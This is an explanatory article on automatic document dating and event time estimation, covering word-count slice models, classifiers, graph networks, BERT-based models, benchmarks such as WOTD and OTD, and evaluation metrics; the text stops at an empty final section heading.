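# How language models date documents and events

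## What is dated, and how the answer is scored

Dating text by computer covers two related tasks. *Document dating* means estimating when someone wrote or published a text, from its content alone. *Event time estimation* means estimating when an event took place, usually from a description about one line long. Work on document dating goes back to the mid-2000s, when researchers compared the words of an undated text with the words typical of each period. Most recent work on both tasks uses language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

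A short news item shows what document dating involves. On 23 February 2007 *The New York Times* reported that a man whose 1993 murder conviction had collapsed "last December" would not face a retrial; his lawyer had announced it "yesterday". Wang, Jatowt and colleagues (2023), in *BiTimeBERT*, use the item as a running example. Its publication date is its *timestamp*. The times it is about are its *content time*, and the opening sentence has three of them: 1993, December 2006 and 22 February 2007. A dating system gets the text without the timestamp and has to come up with 2007, although the only year in that sentence is 1993. (Other names are in use. Some researchers call the timestamp the document creation time, and Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *It's High Time*, a survey of question answering about time, use "focus time" for the period a document mainly discusses. Their example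 is an article from 2013 about the 2010 Academy Awards.)

For event time estimation, a typical input from Wang and colleagues is "Nineteen European nations agree to forbid human cloning," and the answer is 12 January 1998. Descriptions in that collection average about 17 tokens (words or pieces of words), so their style gives hardly any clue to the date. Someone who remembers that Dolly the cloned sheep made headlines in 1997 can get within a year or two, but would have to know or look up the exact day. Event time estimation therefore depends heavily on knowledge of the world, while document dating can sometimes succeed on wording alone.

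A text's timestamp and content time can lie centuries apart. A Wikipedia biography of Napoleon has a timestamp after 2001 and a content time around 1800. In *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues*, Kumar and Lease (2012) applied one family of methods to both kinds of date, predicting the midpoint of a person's life from a biography and the year of publication from a short story. Some documents have no single date. *Shamela* (2016), which describes a large corpus of historical Arabic, mentions a text whose two best candidate dates were the 9th and the 15th century. Both were right in a way, because the text was a reorganised version of a 9th-century work with a 15th-century commentary.

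### Who needs the dates

For archivists, the problem is missing dates in a catalogue. Most of those in the Arabic corpus were never entered, and a person can usually recover them one at a time from the record or the text. Historians have the same problem with old newspapers. *Text2Time* (2023), a study of dating news articles, notes that many historical articles lack a publication date, and that dates would let an analyst track how sentiment towards climate change, for example, changed over the years.

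Search engines need document dates, but the timestamps of most web documents are missing or untrustworthy, according to *AD3* (Ray, Dasgupta and Talukdar, 2019). Carbon Date, a tool that Piryani and colleagues describe, ignores a page's text and estimates its date from traces such as the first tweet of its link and its earliest archived snapshot. These traces can help date a web page from 2012 but not a pamphlet from 1840. Search engines also need to know when events happened. For example, a user might ask which Munch painting thieves took from the National Gallery in Oslo, without giving a date. A system that first places the theft in 1994 can concentrate on articles from around then.

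The newest users of document dating are people who build training data. Some of them make *vintage language models*, which learn only from text written before a chosen historical date. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) assembled a historical corpus of 54 billion tokens and filtered it extensively by date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, along with models trained on it. It also describes ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, an English-language series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024, which lets researchers test forecasts on a model that has not seen the outcome. This work depends on accurate dates, because a misdated document can introduce *temporal leakage*, the presence of text from after the cutoff date in the training data.

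### The clues in a text

Time expressions are the obvious clue to a document's date, but some help more than others. "March 2023" is explicit, "last week" is relative, "recently" is vague, and "Clinton's presidency" names a period without using any word for time. Programs called temporal taggers find the standard kinds and convert them to calendar form, so that "yesterday" in an article of 23 February 2007 becomes 2007-02-22. But converting a relative expression requires the document's timestamp, which is what document dating is trying to find. The date then has to be inferred from other evidence in the text. A text that looks back on a conviction in 1993 can't be older than 1993, and words like "before" and "after" indicate the order of its events. *Dating Documents using Graph Convolution Networks* (2019) gives an example of a document whose correct date, 1999, can be inferred only by combining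 its time expressions with its grammar.

Names of people are nearly as useful. Wang, Jatowt and Cai (2024), in a follow-up to the BiTimeBERT work, point out that "Sam Altman" suggests a text from about 2022 or later, whereas "New York" fits almost any year. They cite an experiment in which adding information about time raised the accuracy of identifying which person a name refers to from 9.63% to 39.91%. The gains for places and organisations were far smaller. Names of people are also common in news articles. In 50,000 articles from *The New York Times*, an automatic tagger found 241,917 mentions of people, nearly five per article, but only 3,893 names of events.

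Topics, vocabulary and spelling also help date a text. An article about fears of the millennium bug is probably from the late 1990s. "Wireless" for a radio set, or "to-day" and "shew", suggests a much earlier date. The difficulty of the prose can help too. *Modeling Language Change in Historical Corpora* (2016) describes earlier work that dated Portuguese texts from their readability scores. A topic or a name may date a text to the month, while spelling changes so slowly that it can hardly narrow the date to less than a few decades.

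### From a language model to a date

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by having the model predict missing pieces of text, which requires no labelling because the text itself contains the right answers. *Pretraining* is the long first stage, on a large general collection of text. Researchers can then continue this training on other material, such as old newspapers (*continued pretraining*), and finally train the model on labelled examples of one task, such as articles paired with their dates (*fine-tuning*).

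To train BERT, released in 2018, Google picked 15% of the tokens in each passage, hid most of them, and had the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. BERT is good at summarising a passage as a vector (a list of numbers), but it does not write prose, and it accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. GPT-type generative models learn to predict the next token from only the preceding ones, and they produce running text by repeating that prediction. A user can therefore ask a generative model for a date, whereas BERT needs an extra component to turn its vector into one.

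That component is usually a classifier. Wang and colleagues take the vector *h* that BERT computes for a special marker at the start of the input, and give each possible date *k* a weight vector *x*ₖ of its own. The probability of date *k* is then

P(*k*) = exp(*x*ₖ · *h*) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ · *h*)

where the sum runs over all the dates on offer, and the system answers with the most probable one. For their *New York Times* articles that means choosing among 21 years, 246 months or 7,475 days. The usual training penalty is −log P(true date), and it has an odd property here: it takes no notice of the order of the calendar. If the model gives the true year a probability of 30%, the penalty is the same whether the other 70% sits on the year next door or two decades away.

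Regression avoids this by having the model output a single number, say 1996.4, and penalising its distance from the true date. But if a text about the outbreak of a war fits 1914 and 1939 equally well, training on squared distance pushes the answer towards the middle, about 1926, when neither war began.

A system can rank either candidate dates or the documents themselves. *Shamela* ranks dates by training a separate small language model on each range of dates, measuring how badly each model predicts the undated text (its *perplexity*), and putting the range with the lowest perplexity first. Wang and colleagues also try a version without fine-tuning. They compare the vector of an event description with the vector for each year from "1987" to "2007" and choose the closest. *Modeling Language Change in Historical Corpora* describes a 2014 method that ranks documents by deciding which of each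 pair is older and then sorting the whole collection. The resulting order can be converted into dates only if some of the documents are already dated.

A generative model writes its answer as text. The prompt in *Time-R1* (2025), a project on reasoning about time, gives the model a news headline and abstract and requires a year and month in the form YYYY-MM. The task there is to predict future events, but the format is the same for past ones. The model may not decline to answer, however ambiguous the information. The prompt is this strict because a model that writes freely can answer "the late 1980s", name a year outside the range of the test, or refuse, and the experimenter then has to decide how to score each of these responses.

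### Measuring how good the answers are

*Accuracy* is the share of items for which the system gives exactly the right unit: the right year if the test is by year, the right month if it is by month. *Mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average distance between predicted and true date, in the same unit. For *N* items,

MAE = (1/*N*) Σ |predicted date − true date|

The two can come apart completely. Here are two invented systems that date the same five articles:

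| True year | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1989 | 1989 |
| 1993 | 1993 | 1993 |
| 1998 | 1997 | 2006 |
| 2001 | 2002 | 1990 |
| 2006 | 2005 | 1988 |

Systems A and B each get two of five years right, an accuracy of 40%. System A's errors add up to 3 years, so its mean absolute error (MAE) is 0.6 years. System B's errors add up to 37 years, so its MAE is 7.4 years. A historian would prefer System A for its smaller errors, which accuracy doesn't measure.

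When Wang and colleagues gave an ordinary BERT model a related news article along with each event description, its accuracy by year rose from 21.65% to 35.98%, but its MAE got worse, from 3.47 to 3.89 years. A plausible reason is that the model used the article's own date, which is right when the article reported fresh news but can be far off when it described an older event.

A few large errors can dominate MAE, so some researchers also report the median error. In Kumar and Lease's test on biographies, the best model had a mean error of 36 years and a median of 22. Scores also depend on the unit of time. 31 December 1999 and 1 January 2000 are one day apart in a test by day but one year apart in a test by year. Accuracy generally drops as the unit gets finer.

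To judge a score, one needs to know how well random guessing would do. With *n* equally likely dates, a random guess is right 1/*n* of the time, and its expected MAE is (*n*² − 1)/(3*n*). For the 21 years from 1987 to 2007, this gives an accuracy of 4.8% and an MAE of 7.0 years; for 246 months, it gives 0.41% and 82 months. Wang and colleagues obtained almost identical *random-guess baselines* by simulation. System B above is right 40% of the time, but its MAE is slightly worse than the expected MAE of a random guess over those 21 years. An accuracy of 5% by month is about twelve times chance.

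Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. A system that always answers 1997, the middle of the range, has the same 4.8% accuracy if the years are equally common, but its MAE is only 5.2 years. A low MAE can therefore come partly from guessing near the middle of the range.

*Macro-F1* penalizes a system for ignoring rare classes. Suppose 90 of 100 books are from the 1890s and 10 are from the 1850s. A program that always answers "1890s" has an accuracy of 90%. F1 is calculated separately for each class. It combines precision (the share of books placed in a decade that belong there) with recall (the share of the decade's books that the system found), as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The program's F1 is 0.95 for the 1890s and zero for the 1850s. Macro-F1 is the plain average over classes, here 0.47, so a rare decade counts as much as a common one.

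### Two newspaper archives

Many of the experiments with BERT models use the New York Times Annotated Corpus. According to Sandhaus (2008), *The New York Times Annotated Corpus*, it holds over 1.8 million articles from 1 January 1987 to 19 June 2007, excluding wire-service stories, and library scientists tagged more than 1.5 million of them by hand with people, places, organisations and topics. Sandhaus (2009), in *New York Times Article on NYT Annotated Corpus*, counts 7,475 issues, one for every day of the period, which explains the number of day classes above. The data provider has since withdrawn the corpus from the catalogue of its distributor, the Linguistic Data Consortium, so anyone who wants to repeat the experiments from scratch has to find a copy elsewhere.

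The Times Digital Archive is older and larger, and its text contains more errors. Its publisher, Gale, offers every page of every issue of the London *Times* from 1785 to 2024, and the University of Hull's *Times Digital Archive, 1785-2024* page lists more than 12.5 million articles. The text comes from scanned pages by *optical character recognition* (OCR), software that turns a picture of print into letters and often gets them wrong. In a sample from 1876, "Commissioners" became "Comnaissioners". Wang and colleagues cite an average error rate above 30% from 1785 to 1932, with a peak of about 60%, so they used the archive to test models but not to pretrain them.

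Such errors damage the clues that dating depends on. In *Assessing the Impact of OCR Quality on Downstream NLP Tasks*, van Strien, Beelen and colleagues (2020) ran the same name-finding program on raw scanner output and human-corrected versions of the same newspaper articles, then checked how well the results agreed. In one article, the scanner output had "Io the Editor of the Berala" for "To the Editor of the Herald". For names of people, the F1 score was 0.87 on the cleanest scans and 0.63 on the worst; for names of countries, cities and the like, it fell from 0.76 to 0.54. A misread digit in a year would presumably do more harm. The early decades of the *Times* archive are the most garbled, so a model could also learn that mangled words mean an old newspaper, and score better than chance without learning anything about the period.

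## Dating texts from word counts and date mentions, before pretrained models

Before pretrained models, most document-dating systems relied on word counts. De Jong, Rode and Hiemstra described an early one in *Temporal Language Models for the Disclosure of Historical Text* (2005). They wanted to make old texts easier to search by linking today's search terms to their historical equivalents. According to *When Was It Written?* (Garcia-Fernandez, Ligozat and colleagues, 2011), de Jong's group had no large digitised collection of old texts, so they tried the method on Dutch newspaper articles from 1999 to 2005.

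### Matching a text to a slice of time

The method starts by cutting the timeline into slices, for example one per year or one per decade. All the training texts from a slice go into one pool, and the share of each word in the pool becomes the slice's word model:

P(*w* | *s*) = (occurrences of *w* in slice *s*) / (all words in slice *s*)

This is about the simplest language model there is. It ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same probability. To date a text *d*, the system works out how probable its words are under each slice's model:

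P(*d* | *s*) = Π P(*w* | *s*)

where the product runs over every word in the text, repeats included. This is the *likelihood*, and the system picks the slice with the highest one. If the collection has many more texts from some periods than from others, the system can also multiply the likelihood by each slice's share of the training texts.

Another way to compare is to treat the undated text as a small word model of its own, with P(*w* | *d*) as the share of word *w* in it, and to measure how far each slice's model lies from it. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

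KL(*d* ‖ *s*) = Σ P(*w* | *d*) log [P(*w* | *d*) / P(*w* | *s*)]

The KL divergence between the text's model and a slice's model is zero when the two are identical, and it grows when the slice gives a low probability to words that the text uses often. The system picks the slice with the smallest divergence. If all slices have the same prior probability, this ranks them in the same order as likelihood does. The logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the length of the text, is Σ P(*w* | *d*) log P(*w* | *s*), and the KL divergence is a constant, the same for every slice, minus that sum.

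The score that de Jong and colleagues used, the *normalised log-likelihood ratio*, also gives this ranking:

Score(*d*, *s*) = Σ P(*w* | *d*) log [P(*w* | *s*) / P(*w* | *C*)]

Here *C* is the whole collection. A word adds to a slice's score only if it is more common in that slice than overall.

All of these formulas break down when a word in the text never occurs in a slice's training texts. Its probability there is zero, which makes the whole product zero, however well the other words fit. *Smoothing* repairs this by mixing each slice's model with that of the whole collection:

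P′(*w* | *s*) = λ P(*w* | *s*) + (1 − λ) P(*w* | *C*)

In Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Dirichlet smoothing sets λ to *n*/(*n* + μ), where *n* is the number of words in the slice and μ is a constant, so the collection has more weight when a slice has little training text.

Here is an invented example with two slices and a vocabulary of three words. The smoothed probabilities use λ = 0.9.

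| Word | Count, 1920s | Count, 1950s | Smoothed probability, 1920s | Smoothed probability, 1950s | Count in undated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wireless | 60 | 20 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 3 |
| telegram | 40 | 20 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 1 |
| television | 0 | 60 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 1 |

Without smoothing, the 1920s have a likelihood of zero because of "television", and the 1950s win with 0.2³ × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.00096. With smoothing, "television" gets a probability of 0.03 in the 1920s, since it makes up 30% of the whole collection and the collection has a weight of 0.1. The likelihoods become

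1920s: 0.58³ × 0.39 × 0.03 ≈ 0.0023

1950s: 0.22³ × 0.21 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0013

and the answer changes to the 1920s. (The KL divergences agree, at 0.27 for the 1920s and 0.38 for the 1950s.) But with λ = 0.99 the 1950s win again, by about four to one. The amount of smoothing decides how much a single unexpected word can count against a date, so researchers tune λ on dated texts that they hold back from training.

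Words also differ in how useful they are. "Tsunami" filled newspapers in late 2004 and early 2005, while "government" is there every week. In 2008, Kanhabua and Nørvåg, in *Improving Temporal Language Models For Determining Time of Non-Timestamped Documents*, gave each word a weight that they called its *temporal entropy*:

TE(*w*) = 1 + (1 / log *N*) Σ P(*s* | *w*) log P(*s* | *w*)

where *N* is the number of slices and P(*s* | *w*) is the share of the word's occurrences that fall in slice *s*. A word that occurs in only one slice has a weight of 1, and a word spread evenly over all of them has a weight of 0. They tested this on archived web pages, mostly from online newspapers. With one-year slices, the original method dated 53.6% of the pages correctly. The weights raised this to 63.1%, and to 71.6% when the researchers also picked out informative words and treated phrases like "United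 States" as single terms. They could also have the system withhold an answer when the two best slices scored almost the same. At the strictest setting, 91% of its answers were right, up from 54%, but recall fell to 33%.

Niculae, Zampieri and colleagues (2014) point out in *Temporal Text Ranking and Automatic Dating of Texts* that wide time slices give answers too vague to use, while narrow ones leave too few texts to learn from. In their historical collections, a one-year slice would have contained a single document. They instead used the pairwise ranking mentioned in the first section and fitted a curve to convert the resulting order into years. They tried this on a history of Wallachia by the Romanian nobleman Constantin Cantacuzino, which scholars believe he wrote in 1716. The estimate was about 1745, with a 90% confidence interval from 1736 to 1753. The interval excludes 1716, perhaps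 because editors changed the text before it was printed more than a century later.

### From biographies to short stories

Kumar and Lease trained slice models on 224,476 Wikipedia biographies of people who lived between 3800 BC and AD 2010. Each biography went into every slice that its subject's life overlapped, so Abraham Lincoln's (1809–1865) would go into three 25-year slices. To test how well ordinary words alone could place a biography in time, they deleted every time expression that a temporal tagger found, and then all remaining numbers. Ten-year slices worked best for the biographies.

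The errors mentioned earlier for the midpoint of a person's life, a median of 22 years and a mean of 36, come from the biographies used for tuning. On separate test biographies, the best model had a median error of 22.5 years and a mean of 37.4. Always answering 1915, the year that the most biographies span, gave a median error of 38.5 years and a mean of 81.1. Answering with the year halfway between the first two dates in the original article gave a median error of zero, because most biographies open with the dates of birth and death, but a mean error of 307 years. Word counts are useful for texts whose dates are missing or hard to identify.

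The researchers also tested the models on Wikipedia's pages about single years, which list the events of each year. The models dated a group of pages about years between AD 150 and 250 to the second century BC, centuries too early. These pages are only 40 to 50 words long, and words like "Roman", "Han" and "dynasty" dominate them. Those words also occur in biographies from the right period, but they make up a larger share of the biographies from around 200 BC, because nearly all the people with biographies from that time are Greek, Roman or Chinese rulers and scholars.

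One test used 678 English short stories from Project Gutenberg, published between 1798 and 2008. Kumar and Lease tuned the settings on some of the stories but took the word counts only from the biographies. The median error was 19 years and the mean 23 on the test stories, compared with 17 and 20 on the tuning stories. Always guessing the middle of the range gave a mean error of 37 years.

None of the training text dated from the nineteenth century. The slice for the 1850s consists of Wikipedia articles written after 2000 about people who were alive in the 1850s. The model could learn from them what there was to write about in that decade, such as the offices people held, the machines they used and the wars they fought in, but not how people wrote. Apparently this is enough to date a good deal of fiction, even though stories seldom mention historical people. The most predictive words in the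 biographies included "wavelength", "electorates" and "teleplay", and rare surnames such as "Cranmer" and "Capote". The least predictive included "goodness", "oneself" and "lantern".

The models work less well on stories than on biographies. Compared with a constant guess, they cut the mean error by 54% on the test biographies but by only 38% on the test stories. They learned to predict the time a text is about, so they can find when a story was written only if it is set close to that date. A story from 1890 about medieval knights would presumably mislead them. The system was also given the range from 1798 to 2008 in advance, which rules out errors of a thousand years. Another limit is that a word count merges all the senses of a word. "Wireless" meant a radio set in 1930 and an internet connection in 2010, and Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Time-Aware Language Modeling for Historical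 Text Dating*, note that most later systems ignore such changes in meaning too.

Another way to date a text is to find out when its words came into use. Dalli and Wilks (2006), in *Automatic Dating of Documents and Temporal Text Classification*, give the example of "blog", which first appeared in a newsgroup in July 1999, so a document containing it is unlikely to be older. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues did this on a large scale for French newspapers from 1801 to 1944. They used Google Books word counts to extract 114,396 new words and 53,392 obsolete ones, each with an approximate date. They also took the birth years of 96,000 people from Wikipedia, since a newspaper can't mention anyone before they are born. Their other evidence was the French spelling reforms of 1835 and 1878.

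One of their excerpts is a concert notice from 1855. It has the old spelling "fragmens" for "fragments", and the concert took place in the Palais de l'Industrie, an exhibition hall that stood from 1855 to 1897. Clues like these were seldom wrong but left a range of decades, so the researchers combined them with classifiers trained on dated excerpts. The combined system found the right year for 10% of the 300-word excerpts and 14% of the 500-word ones, while a random guess among the 144 possible years would be right 0.7% of the time. The task was hard because the organisers of the test had removed all dates and the scanned text was full of errors.

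### Using the years that a text mentions

A word-count model treats "2000" like any other word. Chambers (2012), in *Labeling Documents with Timestamps*, illustrates the problem with an article about a museum fund-raiser where guests would preview a new planetarium that "does not officially open until February 2000". The article must have been written before that date, and it is from 1999, but an ordinary classifier gave 2001 about the same probability as 1999.

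Chambers used the grammar around each year in two ways, one of which was as extra input to the document classifier. This *maximum entropy* classifier turns scores into probabilities with the same formula as the BERT classifier of Wang and colleagues, but it computes the scores from word counts and hand-made features instead of BERT's vector. The features included the word that governs a year (such as "since" in "since 1997"), the tense of the nearest verb, and multi-word names of people, places and organisations.

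The other way was to use a separate classifier for the years mentioned in a text. For each mention, it estimated the probabilities that the year was before, after or the same as the year of writing. A program can label the training examples automatically. For example, if an article from 1997 contains "in the year 2000", the program labels that mention as later than the article. Chambers replaced the digits with a placeholder so that what the classifier learned from "until 2000" would also apply to "until 2005". It chose correctly between before, after and same year for 92.2% of mentions.

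To get from there to a date, the system goes through the candidate years. If the planetarium article were from 1999, or from any earlier year, "2000" would lie in the future. All those years therefore receive the probability of "after", which is high for a phrase with "until". If the article were from 2001, "2000" would lie in the past, so 2001 receives the low probability of "before". The system adds up these values over all the years mentioned in the text, rescales them to sum to one, and mixes the result with the output of the document classifier:

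P(*y* | *d*) = 0.35 P_document(*y* | *d*) + 0.65 P_mentions(*y* | *d*)

Chambers set the weights by trying different values on articles held back for the purpose.

### Reprinted stories and random splits

Testing a classifier on a randomly chosen part of the collection, as is usual, can give misleading results with news because newspapers and agencies often reprint the same story on the same day with hardly any changes. Chambers found that over 10% of the articles in the *New York Times* section of Gigaword, a large collection of news text, were copies or near-copies of another article. He counted two articles as copies if their first two sentences matched. After a random split, the system can often date a test article by finding its copy in the training data. Even for an article without a copy, the training data will usually include related articles from the same day, such as other reports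 of the same plane crash.

In a test by Kanhabua and Nørvåg, the original method was right for 53.6% of pages with one-year slices and 53.4% with one-week slices. If it had recognised the general vocabulary of a period, it should have done far better by year, because there are about 52 one-week slices for every one-year slice. It probably succeeded mostly when the training pages covered the same story as the test page, which would identify the week as easily as the year. The training and test pages came from different news sites, but news sites report the same events. According to Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues, de Jong and colleagues got better results with models of individual documents than with models of whole slices, which also fits this explanation.

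Dalli and Wilks trained their system on articles drawn at random from nine years of Gigaword, an average of about 20 per day. The system relied on regular cycles in word frequency, such as the peak in "Monday" on Mondays, and it identified the correct year for 87.8% of 678,924 other articles.

Chambers kept the periods apart. He trained on articles from January to May and September to December, tuned on July, and tested on June and August, for ten years between 1995 and 2006. (He skipped 2002 and 2003, for which the collection has few articles.) There were 725,468 training articles and 113,000 test articles, the same number for each year, so chance was 10%. His results for the older methods and his own were:

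| Method | Accuracy by year |
|---|---|
| Word score of de Jong and colleagues | 24.1% |
| The same, with word filters from Kanhabua and Nørvåg | 29.1% |
| Maximum entropy classifier on words | 45.1% |
| … with grammar around years | 48.3% |
| … and names | 51.4% |
| … and the classifier for mentioned years | 53.4% |

Replacing the slice models with a classifier produced the biggest gain, 16 points, before any special treatment of time was added. Slice models describe the typical vocabulary of each year, most of which is the same every year, while a classifier gives more weight to the words that distinguish one year from another. The special treatment of time and names added another 8 points overall, and nearly 12 points for the 60% of articles that mention a year.

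We can't tell how much of the gap between 87.8% and 53.4% is due to the split, because the systems and the articles also differed. Chambers's split isn't completely strict either. It tests on unseen months from years that are in the training data, and a trial or an election campaign can run from May to September, so the training data still covers many of the stories in the test articles. A random split is more realistic for some purposes. An archivist with a few undated cuttings from a well-catalogued newspaper, for example, would be happy for the system to find the same story in another issue. But scores from a random split are weak evidence of how the system would do on a document that isn't closely related to any in the training data.

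### Graph networks

*Dating Documents using Graph Convolution Networks* (2018) introduced NeuralDater, which it describes as the first neural network for document dating. NeuralDater starts with a standard vector for each word, then adjusts each vector to its context using a network that reads the text in both directions. Two *graph convolution networks* then pass information along links between words.

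In one of these networks, the links follow the grammar of each sentence, so that a verb can influence its subject even when many words stand between them. In the other, the links come from a program that finds events and time expressions and decides which of them came earlier. This second graph has an extra node for the document's unknown date. In each layer of a graph network, a node *v* gets a new vector from its neighbours *u*:

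*h*′ᵥ = ReLU( Σᵤ *g*ᵤᵥ (*W* *h*ᵤ + *b*) )

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *W* and *b* depend on the kind of link, so "before" and "after" can have different effects. The program that drew the graph makes mistakes, so the model has a gate *g*, a number between 0 and 1, which it can learn to lower to reduce the effect of unreliable links. Finally, a classifier chooses a year from the vector of the date node and the average of all the word vectors.

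In the first section's example from 1999, a sentence about 1995 is followed later by one that begins "Four years after". A system that uses only explicit years tends to predict 1995 or a year next to it. The time graph links "1995", "four years after" and the date node, which gives the network the information it needs to infer 1999.

The researchers used about 675,000 Associated Press articles from 1995 to 2010 and 647,000 *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 1996. Ray and colleagues used the same data for AD3, the successor to NeuralDater. The accuracies by year were:

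| System | Associated Press | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| BurstySimDater (2014), based on sudden rises in word use | 45.9% | 38.5% |
| Joint model of Chambers | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| Maximum entropy on words and normalised time expressions | 57.5% | 50.5% |
| NeuralDater | 64.1% | 58.9% |
| AD3 | 68.2% | 62.2% |

NeuralDater's reported gain of 19 points is its average lead over BurstySimDater, the weakest system in the table. It leads the best word-based classifier by 6.6 points on the Associated Press articles and 8.4 on the *Times*. In tests on the Associated Press articles with parts of the network removed, the part that reads the text in both directions got 58.6% by itself. Adding the time graph raised this to 60.5%, then the grammar graph to 62.7%, and finally the gates to 64.1%.

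AD3 changes how the system combines its evidence. NeuralDater averages all word vectors equally, whereas AD3 learns a weight for each word, a technique called *attention*:

α*ₜ* = exp(*u*ₜ · *c*) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ · *c*)

Here *u*ₜ is a vector computed from word *t*, and *c* is a vector that training adjusts so that useful words get high weights. In an article from 1996, the words with high weights included "1995", "said", "inflation" and "Israel". AD3 also uses attention in the time graph. It trains the word part and the time part as separate systems, then mixes their probabilities about half and half. On the Associated Press articles, the mixture scored 68.2%, compared with 65.6% for the word part and 63.9% for the time part, so the two parts evidently make different mistakes.

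Both projects used a random split, years after Chambers had warned against it, and neither describes removing copies of articles. All the systems in the table used the same articles, so their ranking is probably right, though large networks can memorise more and may benefit more from copies. The absolute scores are harder to trust. Chambers's joint model scored lower here on the *Times* articles (42.5%) than in his own stricter test (53.4%), which also had ten years to choose from. The choice of articles, or how the later researchers set up his model, must have mattered at least as much as the split.

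NeuralDater had trouble with articles that covered minor local incidents and gave no date, articles that mentioned several misleading years, and events from outside the years it was trained on. Ray and colleagues report that attention helped with the misleading years. For the other two problems, both teams suggested adding outside knowledge, such as facts about the people and organisations in an article. A pretrained model like BiTimeBERT learns some of that knowledge before it is trained to date texts.

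## The first benchmarks for dating events from short descriptions

A news article gives a dating system several hundred words, but a one-sentence description of an event contains only a few names, a verb, and perhaps an object that existed only in some periods. The sentence seldom includes a date, and its style doesn't indicate when the event happened because a present-day editor wrote it. For example, "Henry IV is proclaimed King of England" describes an event from 1399 in modern English.

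The obvious remedy is to look the event up, which makes the task more like question answering. But Honovich, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Machine Reading of Historical Events* that the usual question-answering system copies its answer from a passage, so it fails if no passage contains the answer. An event-dating system can still make an estimate. If the text it finds mentions a spacecraft, the event probably took place after 1900; if it mentions a sword, probably before. Similarly, no text from 2010 can contain the date of Donald Trump's election as president, but a system that recognises his name could at least infer that the event is recent.

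### Events from seven centuries

Honovich and colleagues collected two sets of events. The first, WOTD, comes from Wikipedia's "On this day" pages, which list anniversaries for each calendar day. It has 6,809 events from 1302 to 2018, about half of them since 1855, and gives only the year of each. Typical entries are the opening of Buffalo Bill's Wild West Show in London (1887) and the first flight of the Gloster Meteor, a British jet fighter (1943). *Towards Effective Time-Aware Language Representation* (2024), the follow-up to BiTimeBERT, reports that the events fall in 635 different years. A random 80% of the events served as training data, an average of fewer than nine per year.

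The second set, OTD, comes from an unrelated website called On This Day and has 75,135 events from AD 1 to 2018. The researchers removed events from before AD 1 and eight events dated in the future, including humanity's fictional first contact with the Vulcans of *Star Trek* in 2063.

For each event, a program looks for related sentences in Wikipedia. Given "The Sixth Coalition attacks Napoleon Bonaparte in the Battle of Leipzig", it picks out three key names (the coalition, Napoleon and the battle) and one key verb, "attack". It fetches the top search result for each name and keeps the sentences that mention one of the other names together with the verb. If there are none, it drops the verb requirement. Among the WOTD events held back for tuning, the program found at least one year for 59.5% and the right year for 35.4%, so a system that could only copy a year from these sentences would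 date at most 35.4% of the events correctly.

The researchers built two models, each in a classification and a regression version. The simpler one averages the vectors of all the words, which discards their order, and adds the median of the years in the retrieved sentences. The other is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that processes a sentence word by word, here in both directions, to build a vector for it. An attention step gives more weight to the Wikipedia sentences most similar to the event description. They also used two baselines. One always predicts the average year of the training events, and the other predicts the median of the years in the retrieved sentences, or the average year if they contain none.

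An exact year is a lot to ask over seven centuries, so the researchers also counted answers within 20 and within 50 years of the truth. To measure how well a model puts events in order, they used *Kendall's tau* (τ). For *n* events without ties,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

where *C* is the number of pairs that the model puts in the right order, *D* is the number it puts in the wrong order, and the denominator is the number of all pairs. A perfect order has a τ of 1, a reversed order −1, and a random one about 0. Suppose a model dates events from 1399, 1777, 1887 and 1943 to 1500, 1850, 1800 and 1960. It swaps the middle two but gets the other five pairs right, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Its mean absolute error (MAE) is 69.5 years. Adding a century to all four answers would leave τ unchanged, so a high τ doesn't guarantee good dates.

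The results on the WOTD test events were:

| Method | τ | Exact year | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | MAE (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average year | 0.005 | 0.3% | 9.4% | 28.2% | 127.2 |
| Word average (classification), description only | 0.627 | 10.9% | 49.8% | 66.3% | 59.3 |
| LSTM (regression), description only | 0.688 | 2.2% | 42.7% | 68.8% | 51.6 |
| Median year in Wikipedia sentences | 0.551 | 13.1% | 56.2% | 66.7% | 64.5 |
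| Word average (classification), with Wikipedia | 0.705 | 9.1% | 61.9% | 74.8% | 45.8 |
| LSTM (regression), with Wikipedia | 0.767 | 2.1% | 51.5% | 77.0% | 38.4 |

Which method is best depends on the score. The LSTM with Wikipedia puts about 88% of pairs in the right order and has the smallest average error, but it finds the exact year for only 2% of events. Its training penalised distance from the true year, so an answer five years off was nearly as good as an exact one. Taking the median year, which involves no learning at all, is exactly right for 13% of events but has a much larger average error. (In their later work on BiTimeBERT, Wang and colleagues compare their model's accuracy of 23.05% on WOTD with an earlier best of 13.1%, which is the score of this simple rule.)

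Three people with a good knowledge of history, none of them experts, tried to date 100 of the events without looking anything up. They were off by 52.3 years on average, about the same as the LSTM without Wikipedia. The best of the three was off by 34.6 years, less than any of the models.

The researchers also deleted all dates from the descriptions and the Wikipedia sentences. On the tuning events, the LSTM's error rose from 39.9 to 47.7 years and its τ fell from 0.774 to 0.732. The LSTM can evidently date most events roughly from ordinary vocabulary.

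Adding sentences from Wikipedia helped less on the OTD events, where it reduced the LSTM's error from 29.0 to 26.7 years. The error of the classifier that averages words rose from 38.2 to 40.3 years, though it fell to 36.7 when the classifier received only the years from the retrieved sentences. OTD has about ten times as much training data as WOTD, and its editors word events differently from Wikipedia's, so the extra sentences may have added more noise than information. Errors are smaller on OTD than on WOTD mainly because more of its events are recent. Always guessing the average year gives an error of 85.7 years on OTD, and the best LSTM reduces this baseline's error by about 70% on both datasets.

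### Searching a dated archive

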